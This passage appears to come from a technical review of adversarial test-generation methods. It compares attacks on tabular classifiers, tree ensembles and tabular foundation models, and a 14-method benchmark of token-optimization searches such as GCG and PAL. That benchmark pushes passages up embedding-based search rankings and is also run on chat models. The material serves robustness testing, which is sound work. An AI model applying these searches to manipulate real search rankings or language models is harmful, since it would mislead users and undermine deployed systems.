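A tester can sometimes detect a weak search without a second method. As the permitted distance from the seed grows, the true worst-case accuracy can only fall or stay the same, because the larger region contains the smaller one. For STG on the credit data, accuracy under CAA was 53.6% at a distance of 0.5, 38.5% at 1 and 48.9% at 5. The rise between 1 and 5 means that, for at least 10% of the records, CAA must have missed failures at 5 that it had already found at 1.

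### Fourteen search methods for text

Text has no equations between columns, but every edit changes the input by a large step. *TROPT* (Ben-Tov and Sharif, 2026) compared 14 methods for text by implementing them in one program and capping the computation each could use.

One of the two benchmarks uses embedding models. Search engines use these models to turn queries and passages into vectors, then rank passages by how close their vectors are to the query's. Each task adds 30 random tokens to a passage, and the search changes those tokens to bring the passage's vector as close as possible to the average vector of a set of queries on one topic. If a string of odd tokens lifts the passage into the top ten results, the ranking has failed, and detecting this failure requires no labeled data.

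Four models, eight topics and three random starts gave 96 tasks. The limit on computation ranged from $2 \times 10^{14}$ to $1.2 \times 10^{17}$ arithmetic operations, depending on the model's size, and was enough for about 350 steps of GCG (the gradient-ranked swap search that ADAPT competed with). Ben-Tov and Sharif ranked the methods from 1 to 14 on each task by the lowest loss they reached.

Three gradient-guided methods had the best average ranks: 2.31 for PAL, 2.48 for MAC and 3.14 for GCG. All three use the gradient to shortlist swaps and then run the model on the shortlist. MAC adds momentum to GCG, and PAL draws its candidates slightly differently. A difference in average rank had to exceed 2.03 to be statistically significant, so the order of these three could be due to chance. The ranking by loss agreed closely with a ranking by how often the passage reached the top ten, even for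 queries the search had not used (correlation 0.95).

The order of all 14 methods also agreed with that in the paper's other benchmark, on four chat models, with a correlation of 0.94. The results there help to separate the gradient from the rest of the search:

| Method | Uses the gradient to choose candidates | Runs the model on candidates | Approximate average rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| PAL | Yes | Yes | 3 |
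| GCG | Yes | Yes | 4.5 |
| RAL | No, random numbers instead | Yes | 5 |
| HotFlip | Yes | No | Last |

RAL is PAL with random numbers in place of the gradient, and it did about as well as GCG. HotFlip chooses candidates by the gradient alone, without checking them, and it did significantly worse than every other method. Checking candidates therefore mattered more than using the gradient to choose them, although PAL's clear lead over RAL suggests that the gradient still helps. The comparison between PAL and RAL isn't exact, because RAL tries 32 candidates per step and PAL tries 128.

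GBDA and PEZ, which relax the choice of tokens, trailed most of the swap searches. So did two beam searches that build the text from a language model's likely next tokens, though these stopped before using a tenth of the compute budget. At a thirtieth of the full budget, the beam searches ranked higher, and the overall ranking correlated only moderately (0.58) with the full-budget ranking. PAL came first at every budget Ben-Tov and Sharif tried. They did not tune each method for each model, so low-ranked methods might do better with other settings.

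### Tree ensembles and searches over permitted edits

Gradient search is largely unusable on tree ensembles because their output changes only in jumps. Random forests average the outputs of many decision trees, and gradient-boosted models such as XGBoost add them up.

*URET* (Eykholt, Lee and colleagues, 2023) treats test generation as a search through a graph, which works for any model that gives an output. Each node is a possible input, and each edge is a permitted edit, such as changing one category or replacing one letter. The tester defines the edits and can add a function that recomputes dependent columns after each one. If the tester defines the edits correctly, every input the search reaches is valid and needs no projection.

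The program starts from the seed, scores the permitted edits and keeps the best few results. It repeats this from those results until the model's answer changes or it reaches the edit limit. The most reliable way to score an edit is to make it and run the model. Looking up the edit's average effect on a sample of training records is faster but ignores the current record.

Eykholt and colleagues tried this on classifiers that approve or reject mortgage applications. The search could change at most two of seven categorical columns, which included age group, loan duration, gender and race. The table shows how often the search changed the decision on 2,000 applications.

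| Model | Try every edit | Look up average effects | Random edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 92% | 89% | 38% |
| Gradient-boosted trees | 58% | 26% | 14% |
| Random forest | 100% | 70% | 27% |

A search isn't really needed for up to two changes to these columns. Each column has two to eight options, which allows 22 single changes and 185 pairs, or 207 altered records per applicant. Running the model on all of them would give the exact share of applicants whose decision can change. The search kept only five records after its first round, so the 58% for gradient-boosted trees is a lower bound. The rates also count all changed decisions, not all of which are errors. A decision that changes with race alone is discrimination, but a longer loan can justify a different decision.

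Eykholt and colleagues used the same toolkit to test gradient search on a different problem, fooling a small neural network that detects web domain names generated by malware. The network's input is 20 numbers computed from the name. In one version, they ran PGD on those numbers and then looked for edits to the name that moved the numbers towards PGD's result. This fooled the network 56% of the time and took 22.8 seconds per name. When they instead scored each edited name by the network's loss, without using PGD, the search succeeded 85% of the time and took 0.36 seconds.

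Only the PGD version had an extra limit on how far each number could move, so the two rates aren't strictly comparable. The limit probably explains little of the gap, because random edits did no worse with it (27%) than without it (23%). A more likely reason, which the researchers also give, is that some of PGD's targets in feature space match no domain name, so the permitted edits could not reach them.

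### Borrowed gradients and tabular foundation models

Gradients from one model can help attack another that has none. *On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models* (2025) ran CAA on random forests and XGBoost, where the CAPGD stage cannot run, leaving only MOEVA's direct search. On the credit data, this cut a random forest's accuracy from 64.6% to 27.5%. The forest's accuracy fell to 6.5% on records that CAA had generated on VIME, so the direct search had made the forest look far more robust than it was. CAPGD alone had cut VIME's accuracy to 3.6%, so most of those records probably came from following VIME's gradient.

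Borrowed records worked less well on the phishing addresses, where the best set left the random forest with 76.3%, compared with 48.3% after the direct search. A tester can try both, since running a model on existing records takes little time.

The researchers mainly studied two tabular foundation models, TabPFNv2 and TabICL, which are large networks pretrained on synthetic tables. Such a model classifies a record without further training by processing it together with a set of labelled examples, called the context. The researchers used contexts of up to 10,000 records and gave the attacks access to both the weights and the context.

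| Data | Model | Before any attack | CAPGD | CAA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing addresses | TabPFNv2 | 97.1% | 47.6% | 25.2% |
| Phishing addresses | TabICL | 96.7% | 82.9% | 20.2% |
| Credit | TabPFNv2 | 59.7% | 22.4% | 9.0% |
| Credit | TabICL | 59.6% | 18.5% | 10.2% |
| Intensive care | TabPFNv2 | 70.7% | 49.2% | 30.8% |
| Intensive care | TabICL | 75.5% | 38.2% | 30.5% |

Neither foundation model was robust, though some ordinary networks did worse. On the credit data, CAA left STG with 52.6% accuracy and RLN with 0.0%. Longer searches again found more adversarial examples, mainly with MOEVA. On the phishing addresses, raising MOEVA's generations from 50 to 200 more than halved the accuracy of both foundation models, while extra CAPGD steps made little difference.

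TabICL's 82.9% accuracy on the phishing addresses also overstates its robustness. On the records generated against RLN, its accuracy fell to 17.5%, lower than under the full attack on TabICL itself. CAPGD had also produced most of RLN's failures. Gradient steps on RLN could therefore find inputs that TabICL gets wrong, even though TabICL's own gradient did not lead to them.

The researchers also tried two defences. One fine-tunes the model's weights on adversarial records. The other, adversarial in-context learning, leaves the weights unchanged and replaces records in the context with adversarial versions that keep their original labels. The table gives TabPFNv2's accuracy on the phishing addresses.

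| Defence | Under CAPGD | Under CAA |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47.6% | 25.2% |
| Fine-tuned on CAA records | 51.1% | 31.2% |
| CAPGD records in the context | 94.7% | 25.9% |
| CAA records in the context | 96.1% | 69.4% |

The last two defences look almost equally good when tested with CAPGD, but putting CAPGD records in the context barely helped against CAA. The 69.4% may also be too high, since the researchers built and tested that defence with the same attack. On the credit data, putting CAA records in the context raised accuracy under CAA from 9.0% to 41.2%, but an ordinary TabTransformer hardened with PGD kept 69.9%.

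### What a fair comparison holds equal

**Model runs.** With its default settings, CAPGD takes ten steps from each of two starting points, or about 20 forward and 20 backward passes per seed. MOEVA makes 10,000 forward passes. If a backward pass counts as two forward passes, MOEVA had more than 150 times CAPGD's budget in the 20 settings above. This makes CAPGD's ten wins more impressive and means that MOEVA's eight wins partly reflect a longer search. But comparing them only at equal budgets would be unfair to MOEVA, because CAPGD gains little from extra steps and MOEVA can gain a great deal. A curve of accuracy against budget shows both effects, which a single accuracy figure cannot.

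Running time depends heavily on the implementation. Ben-Tov and Sharif compared their version of GCG with another popular one, using the same settings. The two reached similar losses after 500 steps, but one took about 60 minutes and the other about 149.

CAA applies the same final constraint check to records from both its stages. Without such a check, a method that ignores the constraints will appear to perform better than one that follows them.

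In the mortgage tests, a random search called simulated annealing changed the decision tree's answer for 97% of applications, compared with 92% for the search that tried every edit. But simulated annealing could make three changes and the other search only two, so the higher rate doesn't show that simulated annealing is the better method.

A tester can measure the gradient's contribution by running a search twice with the same rules, budget and number of candidates, once with the real gradient and once with random numbers in its place. RAL comes close to this for text. None of the table experiments above includes such a control. They compare whole methods, so they don't show how much of CAPGD's success comes from its gradient.
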